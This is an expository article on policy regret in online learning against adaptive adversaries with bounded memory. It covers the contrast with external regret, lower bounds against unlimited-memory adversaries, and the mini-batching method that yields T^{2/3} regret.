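# Policy regret against opponents with limited memory: switching costs and the T^{2/3} barrier

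## Online learning against an opponent that reacts, and two definitions of regret

Online learning is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies long series of decisions, where each decision brings a loss and the decision-maker has to improve along the way. Theorists judge the result by regret, which is the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss that some simple alternative would have brought, usually one action repeated throughout. This comparison is straightforward when the decisions don't affect the outside world, as with a forecaster, who would have had the same weather after predicting rain every day. But a trader whose orders move prices would have met other prices by trading differently. In the trader's case, "what the alternative would have lost" has two readings, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same behavior.

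Policy regret accounts for the opponent's reactions. It is the learner's loss minus the loss the learner would have had by following the alternative from the first round, with the opponent reacting to those actions instead. How small the learner can keep it depends mostly on how far back the opponent remembers. If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee anything useful. If the opponent remembers only the last few actions, the best guarantee grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for an opponent that does not react at all.

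### The repeated game

A learner and an adversary play $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the learner chooses an action $X_t$ from $k$ options and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The adversary is whatever sets the losses, such as a competitor, a market or a communication network. It need not be hostile, but the guarantees must hold even if it is.

On each round, the learner forms a probability distribution over the actions and draws $X_t$ from it. A deterministic learner would fail even if the adversary fixed all losses beforehand, because an adversary who knew the learner's rule could assign a loss of 1 to the action it would take on each round and 0 to the rest. After $T$ rounds the learner would have lost $T$, while some action would have lost at most $T/k$, because the $T$ ones are divided among $k$ actions.

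How well the learner can do depends heavily on what it sees after each round. Under full-information feedback, it sees that round's loss for every action. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time but can look up how every stock did at the end of the day. Under bandit feedback, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes a sender who repeatedly chooses a route for data packets through a network and learns only the loss of the route it used.

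With full information, the learner sees the loss each action would have incurred this round, given the actions it actually played earlier. When the adversary reacts, this can differ from the loss the action would have incurred had the learner played it from the start, which the learner does not observe.

### A reacting adversary as a plan written in advance

An adaptive adversary is one whose losses may depend on the learner's earlier actions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) have the adversary choose loss functions $f_1, \dots, f_T$ before the first round, where $f_t$ takes as input the whole sequence of actions $(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ up to and including round $t$. Choosing in advance does not weaken the adversary, because the functions already contain a response to every possible past. On round $t$ the learner suffers the loss $f_t(X_1,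 \dots, X_t)$, which is random only because the learner draws its actions at random.

The written plan also determines the losses the learner would have incurred with other sequences of actions. If the learner had played some action $y$ on every round, its loss on round $t$ would have been $f_t(y, \dots, y)$, though the learner may never see this number.

Limits on what $f_t$ may depend on give adversaries of different strength:

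| Adversary | Loss on round $t$ | Past actions that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\ell_t(x_t)$ | none |
| Oblivious with switching costs | $\ell_t(x_t) + c\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_t \neq x_{t-1}]$ | the last one, and only whether it differs from the current one |
| $m$-memory-bounded | $f_t(x_{t-m}, \dots, x_t)$ | the last $m$ |
| Unrestricted adaptive | $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ | all |

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The switching cost $c$ is usually 1, and none applies in the first round. Adding this cost can raise a round's loss to 2, but halving every loss restores the range $[0,1]$ and changes only constants.

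The investor in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' example fits the first two rows. If her trades are too small to move the market, the market is oblivious. If she also pays a fixed commission on every trade, she faces switching costs. One could extend the example to an investor who trades so heavily that yesterday's order shifts today's prices. She faces a general adversary with memory 1, because yesterday's action can change today's losses in any way, not just by adding a fee.

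When the learner has $k$ actions, an adversary with memory $m$ can tell apart $k^m$ different recent pasts, which is 100,000 for ten actions and a memory of five. Arora and colleagues cite this exponential growth to distinguish their problem from reinforcement learning, where a learner typically moves through a manageable set of states and learns how to act in each.

The memory bound counts the *learner's* actions, which can mislead in a game between two players. For example, a shopkeeper might refuse credit whenever the customer failed to pay the day before or he himself refused credit the day before. He looks back only one day, but a single missed payment makes him refuse credit forever, so his memory is unlimited when measured by the customer's actions alone. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) objects to the bounded-memory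 assumption because an early deviation can affect play well beyond $m$ rounds later, even when every player's strategy uses finite memory.

Apart from the limit on memory, the definition lets the adversary change its functions arbitrarily from round to round, so $f_7$ and $f_8$ need have nothing in common. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers a narrower kind of opponent, whose response is given by a fixed map $R$ of the learner's last $m$ policies. In that paper, a policy is a full plan for one episode of play. Once the learner has used a policy $\pi$ for $m$ episodes in a row, the response remains $R(\pi, \dots, \pi)$ until the learner switches to another policy.

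### Which past stands behind the alternative

Take the comparator, the course of action against which the learner is judged, to be one action $y$ repeated throughout. External regret, the standard measure, is

$$\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right].$$

Policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

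Both definitions start from the learner's expected loss, but they differ in which actions precede $y$ when its loss is computed. External regret keeps the learner's own past actions, $X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}$, while policy regret assumes the learner played $y in every earlier round. If the adversary is oblivious, past actions don't affect the loss and the two formulas coincide. Otherwise, external regret describes a strange scenario in which, as Arora and colleagues put it, the adversary reacts to the learner's original sequence while the learner somehow secretly plays another.

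The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference in numbers. In this game each of two players either cooperates or defects. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Let the opponent play Tit-for-Tat: cooperate on the first round, then copy the learner's previous move. Liu and colleagues use a version in which mutual cooperation pays 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2; as losses, these become 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose further that defecting against a cooperator costs 0 and cooperating against a defector costs 1. Because the opponent copies, the learner's loss depends only on its own last two moves:

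| Learner's previous move | Loss if it now cooperates | Loss if it now defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated (or first round) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defected | 1 | 0.8 |

This is an adversary with memory 1. A learner that defects on all of 1,000 rounds loses nothing on the first round and 0.8 on each of the other 999, for a total of 799.2. External regret keeps the learner's past defections in place when evaluating an alternative action. If the learner cooperated on round 500 after 499 defections, the opponent would still be copying a defection, so the learner would lose 1 instead of 0.8. The same holds on every round except the first. No alternative beats constant defection, so external regret is zero. Policy regret replaces the past actions too. After 499 rounds of cooperation, the opponent would also cooperate on round 500, and the learner would lose 0.4. Constant cooperation would have lost 400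 in total, so policy regret is 399.2.

A learner that always cooperates has the opposite result. It loses 400 in total. With its cooperative past held fixed, a defection on any round incurs a loss of 0, so the comparator "always defect" has a total loss of 0 and external regret is 400. But a learner that had actually defected throughout would have lost 799.2, so the cooperating learner's policy regret is zero.

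de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, used the same pairing to criticize learning algorithms built around external regret. Such an algorithm learns to defect and looks blameless, though its owner would regret using it very much on hearing that the other side had been playing Tit-for-Tat. Liu and colleagues add that if both players minimize external regret, their average play converges to mutual defection, with 0.2 each, while two Tit-for-Tat players earn 0.6 each and incur external regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

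With switching costs, the distortion takes another form. Suppose the underlying losses are all zero and the learner alternates between two actions, incurring a switching cost of 1 on every round after the first. Always playing the same action incurs no switching cost, so policy regret is $T-1$. External regret is only about half of that, because its formula keeps the learner's actual previous action and therefore adds a switching cost to the constant comparator's loss on every second round, even though a learner that always played that action would never switch.

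### Low external regret by sabotage

A learner can make external regret small by lowering its own loss or by raising the loss of the alternatives. Arora and colleagues give an extreme case of the latter, in which the adversary responds to a certain action $b$ by assigning a loss of 1 to every action on the following round. A learner that always plays $b$ loses 1 on every round from the second onward. In external regret, each alternative is evaluated against the learner's actual past actions, so it also loses 1 on those rounds. External regret therefore stops growing after the first round, even though the learner has not learned which actions are good. If repeating some other action would have given a loss of 0.1 per round, policy regret grows by 0.9 per round.

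This can happen even when the adversary is not malicious, as Tit-for-Tat shows in a milder form. The problem is that external regret compares the learner's payoff with one that nobody could have obtained. The bounds on external regret are not themselves weak. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) argues that, in economic settings where one side tries to sort the other by its private information, requiring low external regret against every possible behavior of the opponent is so demanding that it forces the learner into revealing experiments.

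A learner can meet the policy regret standard without meeting the other one, as the cooperator above shows. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that meeting one standard can even make it impossible to meet the other.

The external-regret formula above takes the maximum outside the expectation, and many papers call this version pseudo-regret. Other papers take the maximum inside, which gives the expected regret and lets the comparator depend on the learner's random draws. Against an oblivious adversary, an upper bound on the pseudo-regret that holds for every choice of payoffs also bounds the expected regret, but against an adaptive adversary it may not, as *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) explains. The two versions are the same for policy regret because $f_t(y,\dots,y)$ does not depend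 on the learner's draws.

### Growth rates

Theorists count a learner as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so that average regret per round tends to zero. Regret is $O(\sqrt{T})$ if it is at most some constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ for all large $T$, $\Omega(\sqrt{T})$ if it is at least some positive constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ for all large $T$, and $\Theta(\sqrt{T})$ if it is both. A tilde, as in $\widetilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$, means that logarithmic factors are omitted. One proves an upper bound by giving an algorithm that achieves it, and a lower bound by showing that for every algorithm some adversary forces at least that much regret. When the bounds match, they determine the minimax regret, which is the regret of the best learner against the worst adversary of a given class.

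Over $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, or 0.001 per round, and regret of $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, or 0.01 per round. If regret grows linearly in $T$, the average regret per round does not shrink as the game gets longer.

Against oblivious adversaries, the regret rate is $\sqrt{T}$ under both kinds of feedback. The standard algorithm for full information is Hedge, which gives each action a weight that decreases exponentially with its accumulated loss and draws the next action in proportion to the weights. EXP3, the version for bandit feedback by Auer and colleagues, has to estimate the payoffs. It divides each payoff it observes by the probability of choosing that action, which makes the estimates right on average. It also chooses uniformly at random some of the time to keep exploring every action.

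Auer and colleagues prove that EXP3's regret is at most $2.63\sqrt{Tk\ln k}$, which is about 3,100 for $k=2$ actions and $T=10^6$ rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{kT}$. Apart from constants, the two bounds differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln k}$, so the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls the rate essentially optimal.

The square root arises because a learner needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ observations to tell apart two noisy actions whose average losses differ by $\epsilon$. If the adversary sets $\epsilon$ near $1/\sqrt{T}$, all $T$ rounds are barely enough. The learner then plays the worse action on a constant fraction of rounds, for an extra loss of about $\epsilon T = \sqrt{T}$. This holds even when the learner sees every loss, and it doesn't depend on the adversary having memory or reacting.

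EXP3 and its relatives also have $\sqrt{T}$ bounds "against adaptive adversaries". These bounds are correct, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that readers easily misunderstand them, because they concern external regret. In the Tit-for-Tat game above, every round of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to the external regret against constant defection. A learner whose external regret stays below 3,100 over a million rounds can therefore cooperate in at most 15,500 of them on average. It spends almost the whole game in mutual defection, and its policy regret is above 390,000.

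### Where the idea came from

The first regret bounds that count the adversary's reactions came from information theory. *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, by Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (journal version 2002), was motivated by applications where actions have long-term effects or where switching between them has a cost. It studies the full-information case, using an algorithm from the same exponential-weights family as Hedge. The algorithm's total excess loss over the best of a finite set of strategies is at most on the order of $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for earlier methods that handled losses without memory. According to Arora and colleagues, Merhav and colleagues used the right comparison but did not explain what was wrong with the usual one.

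de Farias and Megiddo did spell it out, coming from repeated games. Their learner chooses among "experts", strategies that each recommend an action. When it picks an expert it follows it for a stretch of rounds, longer each time that expert's turn comes, and it scores an expert only by the rewards earned while following it. The opponent thus has time to respond to the expert, and the learner gets to see the response. They proved that such a learner eventually does as well as the best expert, provided the opponent is "flexible", which means roughly that the average reward from following an expert settles at a value that does not depend on what happened before. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004) they extended the approach to what they called reactive environments, ones that respond to an agent's actions, and a journal article followed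 in 2006. They had given up regret as the yardstick, however, which made their results hard to set beside those of the rest of the field.

Arora and colleagues introduced the term "policy regret" in a 2012 paper. They thought that online-learning research had largely overlooked the problem apart from these two lines of work. They kept the standard framework and changed only the history on which the comparator is evaluated. For bandit feedback and an adversary with bounded memory, they obtained a rate of $T^{2/3}$, which Merhav and colleagues had already reached with full information. They had no lower bound for bounded memory, so they could not say whether a better algorithm might achieve $\sqrt{T}$.

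## Why no learner succeeds against unlimited memory

No learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every adversary that may react to the learner's whole past. The first theorem in Arora and colleagues' 2012 paper shows that for every learner there is an adaptive adversary that forces policy regret of $\Omega(T)$, measured against the best constant action. The adversary in their proof observes one action and remembers it for the rest of the game.

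### The first-action adversary

Take any learner, and let $y$ be an action that it plays in round 1 with probability $p > 0$. The adversary charges nothing in round 1. On every later round its loss function is

$$f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 = y],$$

so the loss depends only on whether the learner opened with $y$.

With probability $p$ the learner opens with $y$ and loses 1 on each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds. Otherwise it loses nothing, so its expected loss is $p(T-1)$. (Arora and colleagues write $pT$, which counts the first round even though it has no loss, but this doesn't affect the rate.) A learner that repeated any other action throughout would lose 0, the lowest possible total, so policy regret is exactly $p(T-1)$.

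External regret is zero, because the current action never has any effect on the loss.

With two actions, $p = 1/2$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the learner's policy regret is 999 in half of the games and 0 in the other half, so expected policy regret is 499.5.

For the regret to be linear, $p$ must not shrink as $T$ grows. With $k$ actions, at least one has a first-round probability of $1/k$ or more, so an adversary that targets the most likely first action forces regret of at least $(T-1)/k$, or 0.1 per round with ten actions. A small change to the construction gives a much larger bound. Let $z$ be the learner's least likely first action, and assign a loss of 1 in every round after the first unless $x_1 = z$. The learner starts with $z$ with probability at most $1/k$, so its expected loss is at least $(1-1/k)(T-1)$, or 0.9 per round with ten actions, while always playing $z$ incurs no loss.

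Randomizing protects a learner from an oblivious adversary because that adversary fixes its losses without knowing which action the learner will draw. Here the loss function takes the drawn action as an input, so the adversary doesn't need to predict it, and randomizing only changes how often the learner's first action is a bad one. The adversary doesn't need to know the learner's probabilities either. If it picks $z$ uniformly at random before the game, the learner's first action matches $z$ with probability $1/k$ however the learner chooses it, and the expected regret is again $(1-1/k)(T-1)$.

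Better feedback doesn't help the learner. Arora and colleagues state the theorem for bandits, but the proof also works under full information. The learner would see a loss of 0 for every action in round 1, and in each later round it would see a single loss shared by all actions. Even if it could read all of the adversary's loss functions after round 1, it couldn't use them to reduce its loss.

The proof requires both that the first action have permanent consequences and that the learner be unable to discover them in time. A learner that knew beforehand which first action was harmful would avoid it. If the penalty stopped after 50 rounds, a bad first action would add only 50 to the learner's loss, however long the game went on. The same structure appears wherever one early decision closes off an option for good, as when an overseer permanently withdraws a permission.

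### An adversary that copies EXP3

Arora and colleagues give another example, specific to the algorithm EXP3. EXP3's past actions and observed losses fully determine its probabilities $p_{1,t}, \dots, p_{k,t}$, so an adversary can compute them too. The adversary then sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it, $f_t(j) = p_{j,t}$.

EXP3 plays action $j$ with probability $p_{j,t}$ and then loses $p_{j,t}$, so its expected loss on the round is $\sum_j p_{j,t}^2$. This sum is never below $1/k$, its value when all the probabilities are equal. EXP3's expected loss over the game is therefore at least $T/k$.

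Arora and colleagues say they can prove that EXP3's distribution converges to the uniform one and that any constant action has sublinear loss against this adversary. They omit the proof, but a short calculation shows why both claims are plausible for the version of EXP3 that works directly with losses. That version estimates an action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the action taken. Against this adversary the loss equals that probability, so the estimate is always 1, and EXP3 multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. After $n$ plays an action has weight $e^{-\eta n}$. The actions EXP3 has played most therefore become less likely, which pulls the probabilities back toward $1/k$.

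If the learner plays only $y$, the adversary's copy of EXP3 receives $y$ as the action played on every round and keeps lowering the weight of $y$, so the loss of $y$ falls exponentially. With two actions, a million rounds and the standard learning rate $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln k/(kT)} \approx 0.0008$, always playing $y$ loses about $(\ln 2)/\eta \approx 830$ in total, while EXP3 loses at least 500,000.

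The example depends on the version of EXP3. Auer and colleagues wrote EXP3 for payoffs, and if the payoff is 1 minus the loss, the estimates are never negative. An action that the learner repeats then gains weight, its copied probability climbs toward 1, and the constant comparator loses almost 1 per round. This version therefore does not have linear policy regret in the example.

Unlike the first-action adversary, the copying adversary does not permanently penalize any choice the learner makes. EXP3 does badly in the two-action game above because it never settles on one action. At any point, a learner could abandon EXP3, keep playing whichever action it had played more often, and lose at most about 830 from then on.

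### Why the √T bounds for EXP3 still hold

For EXP3, Arora and colleagues cite a regret bound of $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$ that holds for any losses an adaptive adversary generates. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 99. EXP3 starts from equal probabilities, so its expected policy regret against the first-action adversary is 499.5.

As in the Tit-for-Tat game, this does not contradict the bound, because the bound concerns external regret. If EXP3 opens with $y$, it loses 999, but after that opening every other action would also have lost 1 on each round, so its external regret is 0, well within the bound. The copying adversary produces the same effect more gradually. Once EXP3's probabilities are close to uniform, every action has a loss near $1/k$ given the actual past, so no alternative looks much better than EXP3's choices.

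A useful guarantee for policy regret therefore has to restrict the adversary. Theorists have tried several restrictions, and the first-action adversary violates all of those below, for different reasons.

### Environments that allow recovery

The most direct remedy is to rule out permanent damage. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) did this before the term "policy regret" existed. In its setting, an agent collects rewards from an environment whose responses may be partly random and depend on the entire history. The only prior information is that the environment belongs to a countable class, and the goal is the highest possible long-run average reward. For such classes, Ryabko and Hutter trace the difficulty to "traps", early mistakes from which the agent cannot recover.

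They call an environment recoverable if, after any history $z_{<k}$ that can occur, some policy $\pi$ still achieves the best possible upper limiting average $\overline{V}^*$:

$$\Pr\left(\overline{V}(\pi) = \overline{V}^* \mid z_{<k}\right) = 1.$$

The upper limiting average is the highest level that the running average reward keeps returning to. The first-action adversary fails this condition after one round. If the reward is 1 minus the loss, the best average is 1, but once the learner has opened with $y$, every policy averages 0.

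Recoverability is enough for an agent to come arbitrarily close to the best average again and again, but not to stay there. For that, Ryabko and Hutter also require recovery to be fast. Suppose one person has acted optimally from the start, while another makes $k$ possibly bad moves and only then learns how the environment works. The latecomer must be able to keep up from then on, apart from a shortfall that grows more slowly than $k$. Formally, after every history there must be a policy $\pi$ with

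$$\Pr\left(r^{*}_{k..k+n} - r^{\pi}_{k..k+n} > d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\middle|\; z_{<k}\right) \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

Here $r^*$ is the benchmark reward of an optimal policy and $r^\pi$ is the latecomer's reward, both summed over rounds $k$ to $k+n$. For each fixed $\varepsilon$, the permitted shortfall $d(k,\varepsilon)$ must grow more slowly than $k$, and the failure probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ must have a finite sum over $n$. Ryabko and Hutter call such environments value-stable, and prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in every member of the class.

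The counterexample shows why slow recovery isn't enough. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, action $b$ always gives 0. In each of the others, $b$ gives 2 once two conditions hold: the agent has played $a$ at least $s$ times, and its longest unbroken run of $b$ exceeds the number of times it has played $a$. The threshold $s$ differs between environments. An agent that has played $a$ 1,000 times must then play $b$ more than 1,000 times in a row to find out whether $b$ gives a reward. If it stops testing $b$ at some point, there is an environment with a higher threshold where it misses the reward of 2. If it keeps testing in the environment where $b$ always gives 0, its average reward repeatedly falls to 1/2 or lower, while always playing $a$ would have earned 1. The agent can recover from any mistake, but recovery takes time proportional to the time already elapsed,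 and no policy does well in every environment of the class.

Ryabko and Hutter also consider environments with traps. They define a worst-case value, the average reward still attainable after the most damaging history, and give conditions under which an agent can achieve it. This value is 0 against the first-action adversary, so the guarantee is trivial.

Their positive results are also hard to convert into regret rates, because they are asymptotic and compare the agent with the best policy for the environment rather than with the best constant action. The best policy is such a demanding benchmark that the class of environments has to be restricted even when actions don't affect the environment. If the class contains every deterministic sequence of observations, for any predictor there is a sequence on which it errs every time. Regret against a constant action avoids this problem, because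 no constant prediction does well on an arbitrary sequence either.

### A budget for reactions

Another approach allows the adversary to remember everything but limits how strongly it reacts. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, use such a condition to analyze COMPASS-Hedge, a full-information algorithm that mixes Hedge with a trusted baseline strategy. Let $m_t(a \mid h)$ be the expected loss of action $a$ in round $t$ after history $h$. Their assumption A1 requires numbers $\varepsilon_t$ such that

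$$\sup_{h,h'} \left| m_t(a \mid h) - m_t(a \mid h') \right| \le \varepsilon_t \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t \in I} \varepsilon_t \le C_E\sqrt{|I|}$$

for every action $a$ and every interval of rounds $I$, with a fixed constant $C_E$. In other words, rewriting the entire past may change the losses over $n$ rounds by at most about $\sqrt{n}$ in total.

Against the first-action adversary, changing the opening changes the loss by 1 on every later round. So $\varepsilon_t = 1$ from round 2 on, and the sum is $T-1$, which exceeds $C_E\sqrt{T}$ for large $T$. A milder adversary could remember the opening forever and still satisfy the condition with $C_E = 1$ if the opening changed the loss in round $t$ by only $1/(2\sqrt{t})$. With two equally likely openings and 1,000 rounds, expected policy regret would then be about 15 instead of 499.5.

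Hu and colleagues prove bounds on pseudo-regret, which keeps the learner's actual past. Under A1, replacing that past with the comparator's changes the comparator's expected loss in round $t$ by at most $\varepsilon_t$. Policy regret therefore exceeds external regret by at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t \le C_E\sqrt{T}$, so their $\widetilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ bound also holds for policy regret. They also allow a larger budget of $C_E|I|^q$ with $q$ between 1/2 and 1, which gives a bound of $\widetilde{O}(T^q)$. The first-action adversary corresponds to $q = 1$, where the bound is no longer sublinear.

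A memory limit does not imply this condition. Hu and colleagues point out that an adversary with switching costs remembers only one action but may still violate A1. With a switching cost of 1, changing the previous action can change the current loss by 1 on every round, so the total sensitivity again grows in proportion to $T$. A1 allows an environment that changes slightly in response to the learner but excludes one that responds sharply every round, even if its memory is very short.

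### Memory that fades or ends

Arora, in the 2026 paper on partially observable games, lets memory decay geometrically. The opponent keeps an internal state $z_t$ and updates it after each episode:

$$z_t = \gamma z_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\phi(\pi^t), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Here $\pi^t$ is the learner's policy in episode $t$, and $\phi$ turns a policy into a vector of length at most 1. The opponent responds with $g(z_t)$, where $g$ is Lipschitz, so its output changes by at most $L_g$ times the change in $z_t$.

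Changing only the first policy changes $z_t$ by at most $2(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.000006 by episode 100. A first-action adversary whose response still differed by 1 at that point would need an $L_g$ of about 170,000. The required $L_g$ grows without bound as the game continues, so this adversary violates the condition for any fixed $\gamma$ and $L_g$.

Decay would not be enough without the Lipschitz condition. For example, if $\gamma = 1/10$, $\phi$ could encode each policy as a digit, and every past policy would have its own decimal place in a rescaled $z_t$. An opponent whose response could change abruptly with small changes in $z_t$ could then read the first policy from the last digit and punish the learner for it forever.

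If the learner repeats a policy $\pi$ for $n$ episodes, the state comes within $2\gamma^n$ of $\phi(\pi)$, the state it would settle at if the learner always used $\pi$. After each change of policy, Arora has the learner wait roughly $\ln(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes for the state to settle, which is 77 episodes for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 1{,}000$. Under further assumptions about the game, policy regret is then $\widetilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ for fixed $\gamma$. The waiting time grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Arora expects that some dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is unavoidable but does not prove it.

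Under a hard memory limit of $m$, the adversary's loss $f_t(x_{t-m}, \dots, x_t)$ cannot depend on any action before round $t-m$. The first-action adversary violates this limit from round $m+2$ on. If it stopped penalizing a bad first action after round $m+1$, it would satisfy the limit, and that action would add $m$ to the learner's total loss instead of $T-1$. So $m$ must also be small compared with $T$, because an adversary whose memory covers a fixed fraction of the game can still force linear regret.

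Within the memory limit, the adversary may still react as sharply as it likes. But once the learner has repeated an action $y$ for $m$ rounds, its loss on each further round of $y$ is exactly $f_t(y, \dots, y)$, the quantity that policy regret uses for the comparator. The learner can therefore evaluate any action after at most $m$ rounds in which earlier actions may still affect the loss. By playing each action for a long block, it can reduce policy regret to order $T^{2/3}$.

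## How holding each action for a block of rounds gives T^{2/3}

Arora and colleagues found a way to turn any bandit algorithm with sublinear external regret into one with sublinear policy regret, provided the adversary's memory is bounded. Their method, mini-batching, wraps the original algorithm (the "base algorithm") in a loop that lets it change its action only once every $\tau$ rounds. The loop works as follows:

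1. Choose a block length $\tau$ and divide the game into $J = \lfloor T/\tau \rfloor$ blocks of $\tau$ rounds each. Fewer than $\tau$ rounds are left over at the end.
2. At the start of block $j$, draw an action $Z_j$ from the base algorithm.
3. Play $Z_j$ on every round of the block. The base algorithm gets no feedback during this time and does not update.
4. At the end of the block, give the base algorithm a single number, the average loss over the $\tau$ rounds, as if it were the loss of one round.
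5. Continue with the next block. On the leftover rounds, play one more action drawn from the base algorithm.

The base algorithm therefore plays an ordinary bandit game of $J$ rounds with losses between 0 and 1. It needs no modification, and the loop can run without the value of $m$, the length of the adversary's memory.

### Why external regret is enough inside long blocks

Suppose that the base algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$ against any adaptive adversary, where $R$ is an increasing function. Arora and colleagues prove that if the adversary has memory $m$ and $\tau > m$, the policy regret of the mini-batched algorithm is at most

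$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The proof compares the learner with a constant action $y$ in two stages. The external-regret guarantee covers the base algorithm's game, where the alternative in block $j$ is to play $y$ after the blocks that the learner actually played. Multiplying by $\tau$ turns average losses into totals. Over the $J$ blocks, the learner's expected loss therefore exceeds the expected loss of this alternative by at most $\tau R(J)$. In block $j$ the alternative loses

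$$\sum_{s=1}^{\tau} f_{(j-1)\tau+s}\big(X_1, \dots, X_{(j-1)\tau}, \underbrace{y, \dots, y}_{s}\big).$$

This uses the learner's actual actions up to the start of the block and $y$ from then on. Policy regret uses $y$ in the earlier blocks as well, so we still have to bound the difference.

From round $m+1$ of the block onward, the adversary remembers only $y$, so the hybrid loss is exactly $f_t(y, \dots, y)$. Older actions can affect the loss only in the first $m$ rounds of the block. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the hybrid and the true comparator differ by at most $m$ per block, or $Jm$ in total. The leftover rounds add at most $\tau$. Since $J \le T/\tau$, this gives the bound.

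The term $\tau R(T/\tau)$ arises because the base algorithm gets only $T/\tau$ chances to learn and every bad choice lasts $\tau$ rounds. Averaging over the block does not reduce this term in the worst case, because the adversary can hold each action's loss constant within a block, which makes $\tau$ observations no more informative than one. The term $Tm/\tau$ covers the rounds at the start of each block when the adversary still reacts to the previous block's action. The final $\tau$ covers the incomplete block at the end and is usually negligible.

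In the Tit-for-Tat game from the first section, blocks change what an ordinary algorithm learns. With blocks of 47 rounds, a cooperative block has an average loss of 0.40 if the previous block was also cooperative and 0.41 if it was not, because only its first round meets a defection. A block of defection averages 0.78 after cooperation and 0.80 after defection. With any block length of three rounds or more, cooperation has the lower average loss whatever the learner did in the previous block, so an algorithm that minimizes external regret across blocks will learn to cooperate. Over a million rounds, the theorem limits EXP3's policy regret with 47-round blocks to about 42,700, compared with more than 390,000 without blocks.

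### From $T^q$ to $T^{1/(2-q)}$

To see how fast the bound grows, suppose the base algorithm's external regret is $R(J) = CJ^q$ for constants $C > 0$ and $0 < q < 1$. The policy regret bound becomes

$$C\,T^q\tau^{1-q} + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer blocks raise the learning cost and lower the memory cost. Arora and colleagues choose $\tau$ to make the learning cost equal to $T/\tau$, which gives

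$$\tau = C^{-\frac{1}{2-q}}\, T^{\frac{1-q}{2-q}}.$$

The learning cost is then $C^{1/(2-q)}T^{1/(2-q)}$, and the memory cost is $m$ times as large. Policy regret is at most

$$(m+1)\,(CT)^{\frac{1}{2-q}}$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. The exponent $1/(2-q)$ is always larger than $q$, by $(1-q)^2/(2-q)$, so the conversion always slows learning, but it never turns a sublinear bound into a linear one.

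EXP3 has $q = 1/2$, with $C = \sqrt{7k\ln k}$ in the bound that Arora and colleagues use. Its blocks have length $(7k\ln k)^{-1/3}\,T^{1/3}$, and its policy regret is at most

$$(m+1)(7k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + o(T^{2/3}),$$

where $o(T^{2/3})$ stands for terms that become negligible compared with $T^{2/3}$. The exponent can also be found directly. For a base algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{J}$, the learning cost is of order $\tau\sqrt{T/\tau} = \sqrt{T\tau}$ and the memory cost is of order $T/\tau$. They are equal when $\tau$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, and both are then of order $T^{2/3}$.

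### An example with a memory of ten

Let there be two actions, a million rounds and an adversary with memory 10. For EXP3, $7k\ln k$ is about 9.70, so $C$ is about 3.115 and the bound is

$$3.115\sqrt{10^6\,\tau} + \frac{10^7}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The formula for $\tau$ that ignores $m$ gives $100/9.70^{1/3} \approx 47$. Because that formula leaves the memory cost ten times as large as the learning cost, longer blocks would help. Setting the derivative of the two main costs to zero gives

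$$\tau^{3/2} = \frac{2m\sqrt{T}}{C} \approx 6{,}420, \qquad \tau \approx 345.$$

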